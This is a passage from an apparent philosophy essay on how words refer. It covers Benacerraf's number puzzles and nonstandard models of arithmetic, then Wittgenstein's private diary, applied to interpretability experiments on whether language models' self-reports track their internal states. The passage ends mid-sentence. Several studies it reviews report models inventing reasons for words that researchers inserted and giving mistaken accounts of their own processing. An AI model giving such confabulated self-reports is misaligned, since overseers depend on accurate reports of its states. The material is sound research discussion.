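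The main objection to the prefix is that it gives up the face-value reading. Physicists don't begin their sentences with "According to physics", so fictionalists need one account of mathematical language and another for the rest of language. It is also unclear what the story contains. If a novelist never mentions whether her detective has a sister, there may be no fact about it, but many mathematicians wouldn't say the same about an arithmetical question that the axioms leave open.

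Geoffrey Hellman's modal structuralism avoids both numbers and fictions by treating arithmetic as claims about what is possible. An ω-sequence is an endless series with a first member, from which any other member can be reached in finitely many steps. Hellman translates "91 is not prime" roughly as "In any ω-sequence that there could be, the member in 91's position is not prime". If ω-sequences were impossible, this translation would be trivially true, but so would the translation of "91 is prime". Hellman therefore adds the claim that an ω-sequence is possible, which doesn't require one to exist.

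But Hellman still has to explain how anyone knows such a sequence is possible, since nobody can inspect one. A mathematician could try to prove that the axioms describing it are consistent, but the proof would rely on another theory, and someone could then ask whether that theory is consistent. Hellman has replaced Benacerraf's question about how we know about numbers with one about how we know about possibilities, which isn't obviously easier to answer.

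Azzouni's nominalism doesn't require translating sentences about numbers into sentences that avoid them. He accepts that there are prime numbers between 10 and 20, and that science can't do without them, but he denies that "there are" always implies existence. For him, only things that are independent of our language and thinking exist. He thinks numbers aren't independent in this way, because mathematicians can create a new subject just by writing down axioms. He therefore has to say "There are numbers, but numbers don't exist", which sounds like a contradiction until he explains that "exist" means more than "there are".

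### Which set is the number 3?

Even if the Platonists are right that people can refer to abstract objects, we still have to ask which objects the numbers are. Mathematicians often build numbers out of sets, and can do so in more than one way. In *What Numbers Could Not Be*, Benacerraf (1965) imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learned set theory before they learned to count. Their parents then told them which sets other people call "numbers".

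Ernie learned John von Neumann's method, in which each number is the set of all smaller numbers. Johnny learned Ernst Zermelo's, in which each number after 0 is the set whose only member is the number before it. Both methods can start with the empty set, ∅, as 0.

| Number | Ernie's set (von Neumann) | Johnny's set (Zermelo) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
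| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

Ernie and Johnny disagree about whether 1 is a member of 3, and about how many members 3 has, because Ernie defines 3 as the set of 0, 1 and 2, while Johnny defines it as the set whose only member is 2. But they agree on all of arithmetic. Both can define "the next number", addition and multiplication, and both can prove that 7 × 13 = 91. They also agree that 1 is less than 3, though they show it differently. Ernie can show it from the fact that 1 is a member of 3, while Johnny has to go down a step at a time, from 3 to its member 2 and from 2 to its member 1. Both can also count forks by pairing them with the numbers from 1 upwards.

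Benacerraf argued that 3 can't be both sets, since they are different. If it were one of them, there would have to be some reason to think so. But the two accounts differ only on points that make no difference to how anyone uses numbers, and ordinary people are only baffled when asked whether one number is a member of another. He thought it bordered on the absurd to suppose that 3 really was Ernie's set although nobody could ever have grounds for saying so. He therefore took the question to be indeterminate, meaning that it has no correct answer, and not just underdetermined by the evidence.

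Frege's identification of 3 with the class of all three-membered classes does not work either, because no consistent version of standard set theory contains such a class. Gaisi Takeuti showed that a form of set theory could be reduced to a theory of ordinal numbers, so it would be just as reasonable to say that sets are really numbers.

The example of Ernie and Johnny is harder to dismiss than Putnam's permutations. Lewis could answer Putnam by arguing that the ordinary interpretation of "cat" is more natural than the permuted ones. But neither Ernie's sets nor Johnny's are the ordinary interpretation of "3", and it's hard to see why either would be more natural than the other.

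### Numbers as places in a structure

Benacerraf concluded that numbers aren't sets, and aren't objects of any kind. Almost anything can serve as 3 if it comes after 2 and before 4 in a suitable series. In his words, "the whole system performs the job or nothing does". Arithmetic studies the pattern that all such series share.

Philosophers who developed this idea are called structuralists. Several of them, including Michael Resnik and Stewart Shapiro, accept that 3 has no properties except its relations to other numbers, but still think it is an object. People can talk about the position of goalkeeper in football without meaning any particular player. In the same way, "3" could refer to a position that Ernie's set and Johnny's set both fill. Whether 1 is a member of 3 is then a question about the sets that fill the positions, not about the positions themselves.

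This kind of structuralist is still a Platonist and has to explain how people know about structures. Hellman's version avoids that problem but has the one about possibilities. Philosophers who think counting is part of what numbers are criticize both versions. They hold that 3 is essentially the number of things in any trio, and that describing it as a position between 2 and 4 leaves this out. Benacerraf agreed that an account of number had to explain counting, but he thought any suitable series could be used to count.

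Benacerraf required that, in any series that could serve as the numbers, people be able to work out which of two members comes first. His example of a bad series uses code numbers for the formulas of logic. The codes of logically valid formulas fill the odd positions, and the rest fill the even ones. The result is an endless series of the right shape, but no procedure can decide for every formula whether it is valid, so nobody could reliably say what comes next. Quine had thought that any series of the right shape would do, whereas Benacerraf excluded this one because no one could count with it. Benacerraf withdrew the restriction in 1996, but other philosophers have used a similar idea against a more difficult problem.

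### Why the axioms allow extra numbers

Ernie's and Johnny's numbers are different objects in the same arrangement, and a structuralist requires only that the arrangement be the same. But the usual axioms of arithmetic don't determine the arrangement either.

The Peano axioms say that 0 doesn't follow any number, that different numbers have different successors, and how to add and multiply. They also include induction. If 0 has a property, and each number passes it on to the next, then every number has it. In a first-order language, which can talk about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers, induction is an endless list of axioms, one for each property that a formula can express. Logicians call any structure that makes the axioms true a model of them. (This has nothing to do with "model" in "language model".)

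Sheffield (2023), in *O Tennenbaum*, explains how to get a model of the Peano axioms with extra numbers in it. The method is to introduce a new name, *c*, and add to the axioms the sentences "*c* is greater than 0", "*c* is greater than 1" and so on for every ordinary number. Any finite selection from this list has a model, because it mentions only finitely many numbers and *c* can be a larger one. If the largest is a million, *c* can be a million and one. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, a list of sentences has a model if every finite selection from it has one. There is therefore a model of the Peano axioms that contains something greater than every ordinary number.

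Logicians call this a nonstandard model. The extra number *c* behaves much like any other. It has a successor and a predecessor, it is odd or even, and it is prime or it isn't. But repeatedly subtracting 1 from *c* would never reach 0. Induction doesn't exclude *c*, because no formula of the language expresses the property of being an ordinary number.

Adding more first-order axioms won't help, because the argument still works if we begin with every true first-order sentence of arithmetic. Two speakers could therefore agree on all of these sentences even if only one was talking about the ordinary numbers. A structuralist can't dismiss this difference as she dismissed the one between Ernie and Johnny, because the two number systems differ in structure.

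Michael Dummett saw a related problem in Gödel's theorem. People seem to have a definite idea of the numbers, but no list of axioms we could write down captures all of it. If so, the meaning of "number" seems to go beyond anything people do with the word. Wright (1994), in *About "The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem"*, observes that this framing assumes every arithmetical sentence is either true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which; someone who gives up that assumption has less to explain.

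### Dedekind's theorem

In 1888 the German mathematician Richard Dedekind proved that a stronger form of induction does settle how the numbers are arranged. Under this form, any set of numbers that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members contains every number, even if no formula describes the set. A language that can express this rule is called second-order.

Suppose two structures satisfy the stronger axioms. We can match the 0 of the first with the 0 of the second, then match their successors, and so on. The matched members of the first structure form a set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by induction this set is the whole structure. The same reasoning applies to the second, so the two structures match exactly. Neither can contain *c*, because the ordinary numbers would then form a set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members but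 not *c*, which induction rules out. Logicians call axioms categorical when all the structures that satisfy them match in this way.

The usual objection is that "every set of numbers" also needs interpreting. A sceptic can take the phrase to cover only some of the sets and leave out the set of ordinary numbers. On that interpretation, even the second-order axioms have models with extra numbers. If the speaker insists that she means absolutely every set, the sceptic can reinterpret that too, as in Putnam's "just more theory" reply. Lewis's answer to Putnam helps her only if something makes her words cover every set, and she would still have to explain what that is. There are far more sets of ordinary numbers than ordinary numbers, so "every set of numbers" is hardly easier to explain than "number".

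Charles Parsons suggested a way for two speakers to establish that their numbers have the same structure, without mentioning every set. Each agrees to use induction for any property that the other can express, including the property of being one of the other's numbers. They can then carry out Dedekind's matching between their numbers. The result holds provided that each takes the other's words at face value. A sceptic who is listening could still interpret both of them as talking about the same nonstandard model.

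### What computing can settle

The American logician Stanley Tennenbaum announced a theorem in 1959 that seems to solve this problem. He proved that no countable nonstandard model of the Peano axioms has computable addition. A model is countable if we can label its members with the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its addition is computable if some program can take the labels of any two members and always return the label of their sum.

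The proof in Smith's *Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2014) uses two sets of numbers that have no members in common but that no program can separate. No program can sort every number into two piles with all of the first set in one pile and all of the second in the other. But every nonstandard model contains an extra number *d* whose factors separate the sets, because the *n*th prime divides *d* if *n* is in the first set and doesn't if *n* is in the second.

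Suppose a program could add in this model. To find out whether 7 divides *d*, it could search for a member *e* such that the sum of seven copies of *e* equals *d* or falls short of it by less than 7. The search would always end, because the axioms guarantee that division by 7 gives a quotient and a remainder. The program could do the same for every other prime, so it could separate the two sets. Since no program can do that, no program can add in the model.

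Philosophers including Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten have used the theorem to explain how people can talk about the standard numbers. Children learn a procedure for adding numerals of any length, so the numbers must be things that people can add by following a procedure. The standard model is the only countable model whose numbers can be added this way. Anyone who has learned to add, and who uses "numbers" to mean the things she is adding, is therefore talking about the standard numbers.

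Button and Smith (2012) reply in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem* that the theorem doesn't solve the problem of how people grasp the standard numbers, if there is one. Using the theorem to solve it seems to be circular. A procedure computes a sum only if it finishes after finitely many steps, and "finitely many" means a number we could reach by counting from 0. If the sceptic can interpret "number" to include the nonstandard number *c*, she can interpret "finitely many" to include *c* steps.

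The circularity is easier to see with a simpler fact. The standard model of arithmetic is also the only one in which every number has finitely many numbers below it. Nobody would expect this to satisfy the sceptic, because she would ask what "finitely many" means.

The best defence is that the argument relies on people's practice of adding, not on their definition of "computable". A child can add without having heard of Turing or finite procedures. This avoids the circle, but as Kripke's sceptic would point out, the sums that people have actually done fit quus as well as plus. To say that the practice also covers numerals that nobody has added yet, the defender has to say which ones. If he says "all those with finitely many digits", he is relying on the word "finitely" again. So computing excludes the nonstandard models only for someone who already knows what a finite computation is.

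### What two speakers share

Suppose two people say "91 is not prime". For a traditional Platonist, "91" names the same object for both of them. For a structuralist, they are talking about the same place in the same structure. This is true of Ernie and Johnny even though Ernie identifies 91 with a set that has 91 members and Johnny with a set that has one. In Hellman's view, they agree about what would hold in any possible ω-sequence, and in Field's, they agree about what is true according to arithmetic. At the end of his 1965 paper, Benacerraf sketched a view on which they need to share only a way of using the words. He compared number words to the marks on a ruler, which people can use to measure things without asking what each mark refers to.

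If traditional Platonism is right, developers checking what a language model means by "91" would have to look for a link between the model and an object that causes nothing. No probe could find such a link, and nobody has shown that people have one either. On the lightweight version, the model's "91" refers to 91 if the word makes the right difference to which sentences are true, so developers would check how the model uses it in sums, proofs and comparisons. They would check much the same things if sharing a number word meant only using it the same way.

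A structuralist would want evidence, from the model's answers or its activations, that it treats 91 as coming after 90 and before 92, and as the product of 7 and 13. The form of the activation for 91 wouldn't matter on its own, just as the number of members in Johnny's 91 doesn't matter. Two models could therefore store numbers in completely different ways and still mean the same by them.

Some of the indeterminacy would be harmless. A model whose numbers worked like Ernie's and one whose numbers worked like Johnny's would give different answers only to questions such as whether 1 is a member of 3. Extra numbers wouldn't affect "91 is not prime", because 7 × 13 = 91 follows from the Peano axioms and so holds in every model of those axioms.

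## Whether a model's words for its own states can be checked against those states

Words for numbers are hard to check because numbers have no effects. A speaker's own states may have many effects, but other people can't inspect the states themselves and have to rely on what she says and does. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein argued that someone who tried to name such a state purely for her own use would fail to name anything.

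### The diary and the beetle

In section 258, Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a recurring sensation. He writes "S" every day he has it. He can't define "S" in words, and the sensation has no outward signs that would let him teach the word to anyone else. He can only concentrate on the sensation as he writes the sign, hoping to connect the two.

Suppose he does this on Monday, and on Tuesday he has a sensation and writes "S" again. He is right if it is the same kind of sensation as Monday's, but his only evidence is his impression that it is. Recalling Monday's sensation a second time doesn't test his memory of it. In section 265 Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the same morning paper to confirm a story. Wittgenstein concludes that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", and so we can't talk about being right here at all.

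The problem would remain even with a perfect memory of Monday's sensation, because any two sensations are alike in some ways and different in others. Both might be dull aches, for example, but in different arms. Concentrating on Monday's sensation didn't settle which similarities count, much as pointing at a rabbit didn't settle whether "gavagai" was true of rabbits or of their parts.

In section 293 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and each person claims to know what a beetle is only from looking at his own. The boxes might all contain different things, the things might keep changing, and some boxes might be empty. If people can still use "beetle" in conversation, its use can't depend on what is in the boxes, so the word isn't a name for it. Wittgenstein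 accepted that people have pains, but he thought that "pain" gets its meaning from a shared practice, in which adults see a child fall and cry and teach her to say that it hurts.

A. J. Ayer replied in 1954 that every check has to stop somewhere. A traveller who doubts his memory of a departure time can look at the timetable, but he still has to recognise the figures on the page. If recognition counts only when something else confirms it, he will never finish checking, and public words can't be checked any more than "S" can. But if some recognition can count without confirmation, Ayer saw no reason why the diarist shouldn't be able to recognise his sensation. P. F. Strawson, reviewing the book in the same year, thought that a man might be struck by a recurring sensation and get into the habit of making a mark whenever he had it. Strawson accepted that people need outward signs of sensations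 to talk about them with each other, but denied that this stops words from naming sensations.

Ayer is right that checks come to an end, but the traveller can still tell that something is wrong when his memory, the timetable and an empty platform contradict one another. Nothing could contradict an entry in the diary. Wittgenstein changes the example in section 270, where the diarist discovers from a pressure gauge that his blood pressure rises whenever he has the sensation he calls "S". He can now report a rise without looking at the gauge, and other people can tell him when he is mistaken. Wittgenstein adds that it no longer seems to matter whether he has recognised the sensation correctly. "S" now has a use and a standard of correctness, but the standard concerns his blood pressure.

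### What "uncertain" might name

Developers can open a language model's box and change what is in it. If the sentence "I was uncertain about that answer" comes and goes with some internal state, they have something like the diarist's gauge. They still have to work out what the word names, and there are at least three possibilities:

- It may name the human state of uncertainty, because the model learned the word from people. The sentence is then true only if a model can be in that state.
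- It may name a functional state of the model, such as a near-even split in probability between two answers.
- It may name nothing. The model may write "I was uncertain" because people write it in similar conversations, whatever its activations are doing.

The functional option covers several states that can occur separately. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) cites work by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models' probabilities matched reasonably well how often they were right, provided the options were suitably formatted. It also cites a case study of how a model distinguishes familiar people from unfamiliar ones, through a mechanism that seemed to operate separately from those that retrieve facts about the person. A model could therefore register a name as familiar while its probabilities were evenly split over the person's date of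 birth. If its use of "uncertain" depended on familiarity, a developer who looked only at the probabilities would dismiss reports that accurately described familiarity.

### Planting a concept in a model

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested a model's self-reports by changing its activations. He made a vector for each of 50 words. For "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The resulting vector should represent bread and little else. He then added it to the activations at one layer while the model processed a new prompt.

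The new prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the model and asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials with no injection. An injection trial counted as a success only if the model claimed a detection before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept correctly. This rule excludes answers in which the model starts writing about bread, for example, and infers the injected concept from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network.

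The model didn't say yes more often when Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, so injection doesn't seem to make it more inclined to answer yes in general. The vector might instead make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming a detection is the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still claimed detections in 18 per cent of 50 trials. Random vectors had less effect than concept vectors, with successes on 9 out of 100 trials even at a much higher strength.

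Lindsey could verify only whether a model detected an injected thought and correctly named its concept. Opus 4.1 also described one injected thought as "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm. Lindsey suspects that the prompt encouraged the model to embellish.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on the word "meant". He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and then filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually replied that it was an accident. If he injected the bread vector into the activations from before that answer, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the vector after the answer had no similar effect. So whether a model writes "I meant to say that"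 depends partly on what its activations contained beforehand, as we would expect if "meant" stood for a prior plan. But when the model claimed the word as its own, it was still wrong about where the word came from, since Lindsey had written it.

### What it takes to introspect

Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. In one of their examples, a model might infer from its wild last paragraph that its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly tokens are picked, is high. The temperature caused the wild paragraph and the paragraph caused the report, so the report meets the criterion.

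Siyuan Song and colleagues objected that anyone who read the paragraph could draw the same conclusion. They hold that introspection must give a model more reliable information about its internal states than an outsider could get by any method that takes no more computation. Lindsey's definition has four conditions. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and this dependence must run inside the model and not through text it has already written. The model must also represent the state as a state of its own. A model that says "love" only because someone has stimulated the units that prompt the word doesn't meet this last condition, because it hasn't represented itself as thinking about love.

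Lindsey admits that he has no direct evidence for the fourth part. His indirect evidence is that a model made more likely to say "bread" can't answer "Do you detect an injected thought?" just by saying that word. It has to convert the presence of the bread concept into a "yes". In a 2026 version of the paper, he cautions that it isn't obvious how philosophical definitions of introspection should apply to mechanisms in a language model.

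Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider it crucial to introspection that a model monitors its states as states, rather than just using them. A model that classifies text as positive or negative uses its activations, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on them. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation passes a threshold. This rule could detect interventions very reliably without monitoring the model's states as states. They compare introspection to what programmers call reflection. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

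Some theories of human introspection demand less. On one view, people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. On another, they interpret themselves with the methods they use on other people. Singh and colleagues accept that models could meet these weaker standards more easily. Someone who thinks that models have no mental states will object to the word "introspection" whatever the experiments show, because a model would have nothing to introspect. A developer who wants to rely on a model's report that "I was uncertain" can leave this dispute open to some extent, because the report can be useful if it depends on the state it describes, just as a thermometer's reading is useful because it depends on the temperature.

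### Whether a model has an advantage over an observer

Felix Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider can't learn from its behaviour. They trained a model to answer questions about what it would do, such as whether it would favour the short-term or the long-term option in a given case. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour and asked it the same questions about the first model. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did.

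Song and colleagues found no evidence that models have special access to their own knowledge of language. They asked open-weight models which sentences were grammatical, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers tend to predict the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. Once the researchers accounted for this similarity, a model's answers gave no extra information about its own probabilities.

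The two results are compatible. Binder's models were specially trained for the task, and they had to predict choices rather than judge grammar. A model might also predict its own choice by working through the case as if it were real, just as a person can find out how she would finish a sentence by starting it. Binder and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. This method would give the model an advantage over observers without needing it to represent any of its own states as states.

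Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came closer to testing reports about what goes on inside a model. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using random weights for different features of the options, and it could then report those weights accurately without seeing its choices. But the model may have been drawing on stored facts about itself that it learned in training. Stored facts can't show whether a report like "I was uncertain about that answer" is true, because it describes the model's state at a particular time.

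Two other tests did not require access to the model's states. In an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model read descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her or hates her, each with a label calculated from the model's activations. The model learned to predict the labels of new descriptions. Singh and colleagues showed that, when the labels were based on the main pattern of variation in the activations, simple classifiers given only the input vectors could predict them at least as well as the model. They also recalculated another set of labels with a probe trained on shuffled data. These labels still reflected the model's activations but no longer matched the meaning of the text, and the model did little better at predicting them than it would have by always guessing the more common label.

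The other test, by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicting beliefs. A prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its activations favoured Paris. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues built a classifier that was given only the two words corresponding to "France" and "Rome" in each example, and it was right 50 per cent of the time.

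### Detecting something without knowing what

The prompt doesn't reveal which trials include an injection, so a model can't pass Lindsey's test by reading the input. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open-weight models, using 821 concepts. They excluded garbled and irrelevant answers. The rates below depend on the layer that received the injection.

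| Model | Claimed a detection | Named the right concept | False alarms with no injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Both models detected injections much more often than they identified the injected concept. "Apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong answers, whatever concept the researchers had injected, and was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong answers should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

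Other results suggest that the models detect an injection and identify the injected concept in different ways. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, but correct ones took up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections at the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual and then guess what it is. Continued injection pushes some of the guesses towards the right answer.

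The controls also give some reason for caution about the detections. At many layers, the models said yes just as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection. At one of the better layers, with a strong injection, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands on 29 per cent of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow on 16.3 per cent. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made either of these claims, so the injection wasn't simply making it agree to anything. But a developer who had asked only about injected thoughts would have overestimated how much the answers showed.

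A model may also deny detecting an injected concept even though it has the information needed to answer correctly. In trials where the models denied noticing anything, Lederman and Mahowald used the middle layers to estimate the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". This ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the late layers then suppressed it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a smaller Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of the conversation, and also found a signal that weakened towards the final layer.

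In Lindsey's experiment, "somebody has altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model's correct report could mean either. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they altered no activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and related everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of the original test, often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" disproportionately often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

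The puzzle of the cow and the horse in the dark arises here too, and an experiment makes some progress with it. These models make many mistakes if "injected thought" means an intervention on the activations, and fewer if it means that something is out of the ordinary. Their behaviour fits the second meaning better, although the prompt had explained the first in plain English. An externalist could say that the words have their English meaning and that the models are poor at telling when they apply, just as many people are poor at recognising elms.

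### Reading what a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe the Jacobian lens, a way to look for states that a model can report. Researchers don't have to plant the states first. The method estimates how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the chance that the model produces each token, either immediately or later in the text.

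A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Each entry here gives the change in one number at the final layer for a tiny change in one number at an earlier layer. The team averaged these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts, which gave a single table J for each layer. To read an activation h, they calculate:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

J · h estimates what the activation contributes to the final layer, and "norm" rescales the result. W converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activation tends to make the model say. Averaging over many texts matters because an activation might lead to the word "soccer" in one text only because of the context. If it does so across many texts, the activation generally makes the model more likely to say the word.

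The lens also gives each token its own direction, so researchers can swap one concept for another. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". They measured how much of the soccer and rugby directions the activations contained, then swapped the two amounts, so that 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5, and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model answered "Rugby".

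Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. The team also made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a part built from lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of a typical vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. Most of what the model represents about soccer therefore seems to have little effect on what it reports.

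The lens picks out directions by their effect on words, so changing them predictably changes the words. The effects on reasoning are more informative. While a model was reading a Spanish passage, the team swapped Spanish for French in its activations. When asked, the model then said the passage was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", and named the franc as the currency before the euro. A state with all these effects works like a thought about French rather than just a tendency to say "French". But when the model continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so it must also have represented the language in some other way that its answers didn't reflect.

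The team also returned to the question about injected thoughts, and started the model's answer with a claim to have detected one. With nothing injected, the most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. When the team injected "lightning" during the question, the model named lightning, but only where the answer called for a concept. So Sonnet's "elephant" may have been a report of something already in its activations. Lederman and Mahowald had used an older and less sensitive lens to look for "apple" in Qwen before it answered, and found a probability of at most 0.014 per cent.

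The lens's output can depend on what the model is asked. In one example, the model was asked to continue a story set in the past. It chose suitable words, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When the model was instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while it was reading the same story. Similarly, a question such as "Were you uncertain?" could lead a model to form a state that it hadn't formed when it gave its answer. Its report might then describe its current state accurately but be wrong about its state when it answered.

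### What the invited commentators dispute

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects responses that Anthropic invited from outside researchers. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it from a "global workspace" to many specialised processes. They call the original paper a landmark but point out differences between models and the brain. Loops between brain regions keep a conscious thought active, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction. They also note that models can give mistaken accounts of how they do addition, so models cannot report some of their own processing.

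Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some of a model's representations are available for both reasoning and report, but they are less sure that these representations form a single system. The lens selects directions that influence what a model writes, so if those directions seem to have unusually wide influence, that may partly reflect how the researchers chose them. Butlin and colleagues also point out that the lens has one direction for each token, while a model may have a single concept for "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", and another for "sheepdog" that matches no token at all. The lens's top-ranked word is then only a rough label for the underlying state. The word "uncertain", for example, could appear for several different states.

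Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies how language models work, repeated parts of the research on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in a form that many of their processes can use. But swaps had only a weak effect on what Qwen reported, and the tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because his team made mistakes or because Qwen was less capable. Nanda would use the lens more to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour than to confirm them, and considers it about as useful as tools such as natural language autoencoders.

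The commentators disagree most about feeling. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, action and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience. Dehaene and Naccache expect that no further problem will remain once scientists fully understand access. Butlin and colleagues think a further problem may remain, and that experience might require living cells or a body. They are very uncertain whether models have experiences. More experiments that swap a model's activations are unlikely to resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept any result about what the model then writes.

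### What would show which state "uncertain" names

An injection or a swap can show that a report varies with a state the experimenters have set. That rules out the simplest version of the view that the report depends on nothing inside the model. It doesn't establish that the word names the state, since the diarist's "S" also varied with his blood pressure. The states in these experiments were mostly thoughts of things such as bread, lightning and rugby. To find out what "uncertain" names in "I was uncertain", researchers would have to set each state it might name separately.

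The researchers could start with questions that produce one of those states without the other. The model would recognise the topic of some questions but divide its probability evenly between two answers, while for others it would find the topic unfamiliar but give one answer a far higher probability than the rest. The researchers could then use steering to change one state at a time and see which change altered the model's reports. Dehaene and Naccache suggest a related study, which would use the lens to test whether a model's reportable states include its confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

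The earlier experiments suggest which controls to include. The model should also answer questions about another model's uncertainty, to test whether steering merely makes it say yes. Some prompts should mention doubt without making the answer less certain. A second model that reads the same conversation should be worse than the first at saying when the first was uncertain. The researchers should also vary the wording of the question, because a report that appears for "Were you uncertain?" but disappears for "How sure were you?" is weak evidence of a lasting state. To meet the objection from Singh and colleagues, they would also need to find a part of the network that represents the uncertainty as a state of the model, separately from the uncertainty itself. Singh and colleagues cite *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) as taking first steps of this kind for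 injected thoughts.

If a model's reports of being "uncertain" varied only with how it split probability among possible answers, developers could check the reports against those probabilities. If the reports varied with several internal states at once, there might be no fact about which one "uncertain" named. If they varied with none, the model would be repeating a human phrase, and developers could not use its reports to learn about its states.

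Even the clearest of these results would leave open whether the model's word names the split in probability or the human state. Someone can say that a child has a fever because her forehead is hot, but "fever" doesn't mean a hot forehead. An externalist could likewise hold that the word names the human state and that the split only prompts the model to use it. An interpretationist would see less reason to separate the split from the human state if the split also guided the model's behaviour as uncertainty guides people's. The two readings would then lead to different conclusions mainly where the human state involves a feeling.

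## Whether incompatible readings of a model can fit it equally well

Suppose two researchers read the same activations. One reports that the model was unsure of its answer, and the other reports that it was sure but expected the user to object. If both accounts predict everything the model does, the researchers need some other reason to prefer one. Quine, who thought "rabbit" and "rabbit part" were equally good translations of "gavagai", would expect such cases and deny that any fact determines which account is correct. Lewis would expect one account to be correct because the contents it assigns are more natural.

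Both philosophers think that fitting the evidence isn't enough to single out a reading, so a tie between readings doesn't by itself favour either philosopher's view. No experiment can exclude every rival, since Putnam's permutation argument produces one from any successful reading. But experiments can show whether readings that differ in ways developers care about still fit equally well as evidence accumulates. If a further test separates them, the earlier evidence only underdetermined the choice.

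### Turning activations into English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presents a way to translate activations into ordinary English. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, describes an activation in fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone.

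The reconstructor is there because nobody has an answer key. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, explains that researchers can't check a description directly when they don't know what the activation encodes. They check instead whether the description carries enough information to rebuild it. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, the quantity to reduce is

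loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers calculate the reconstruction loss by subtracting each number in the reconstruction from the matching number in the original, squaring the differences and adding them up. They train the reconstructor to reduce this loss directly. They train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to a smaller loss.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

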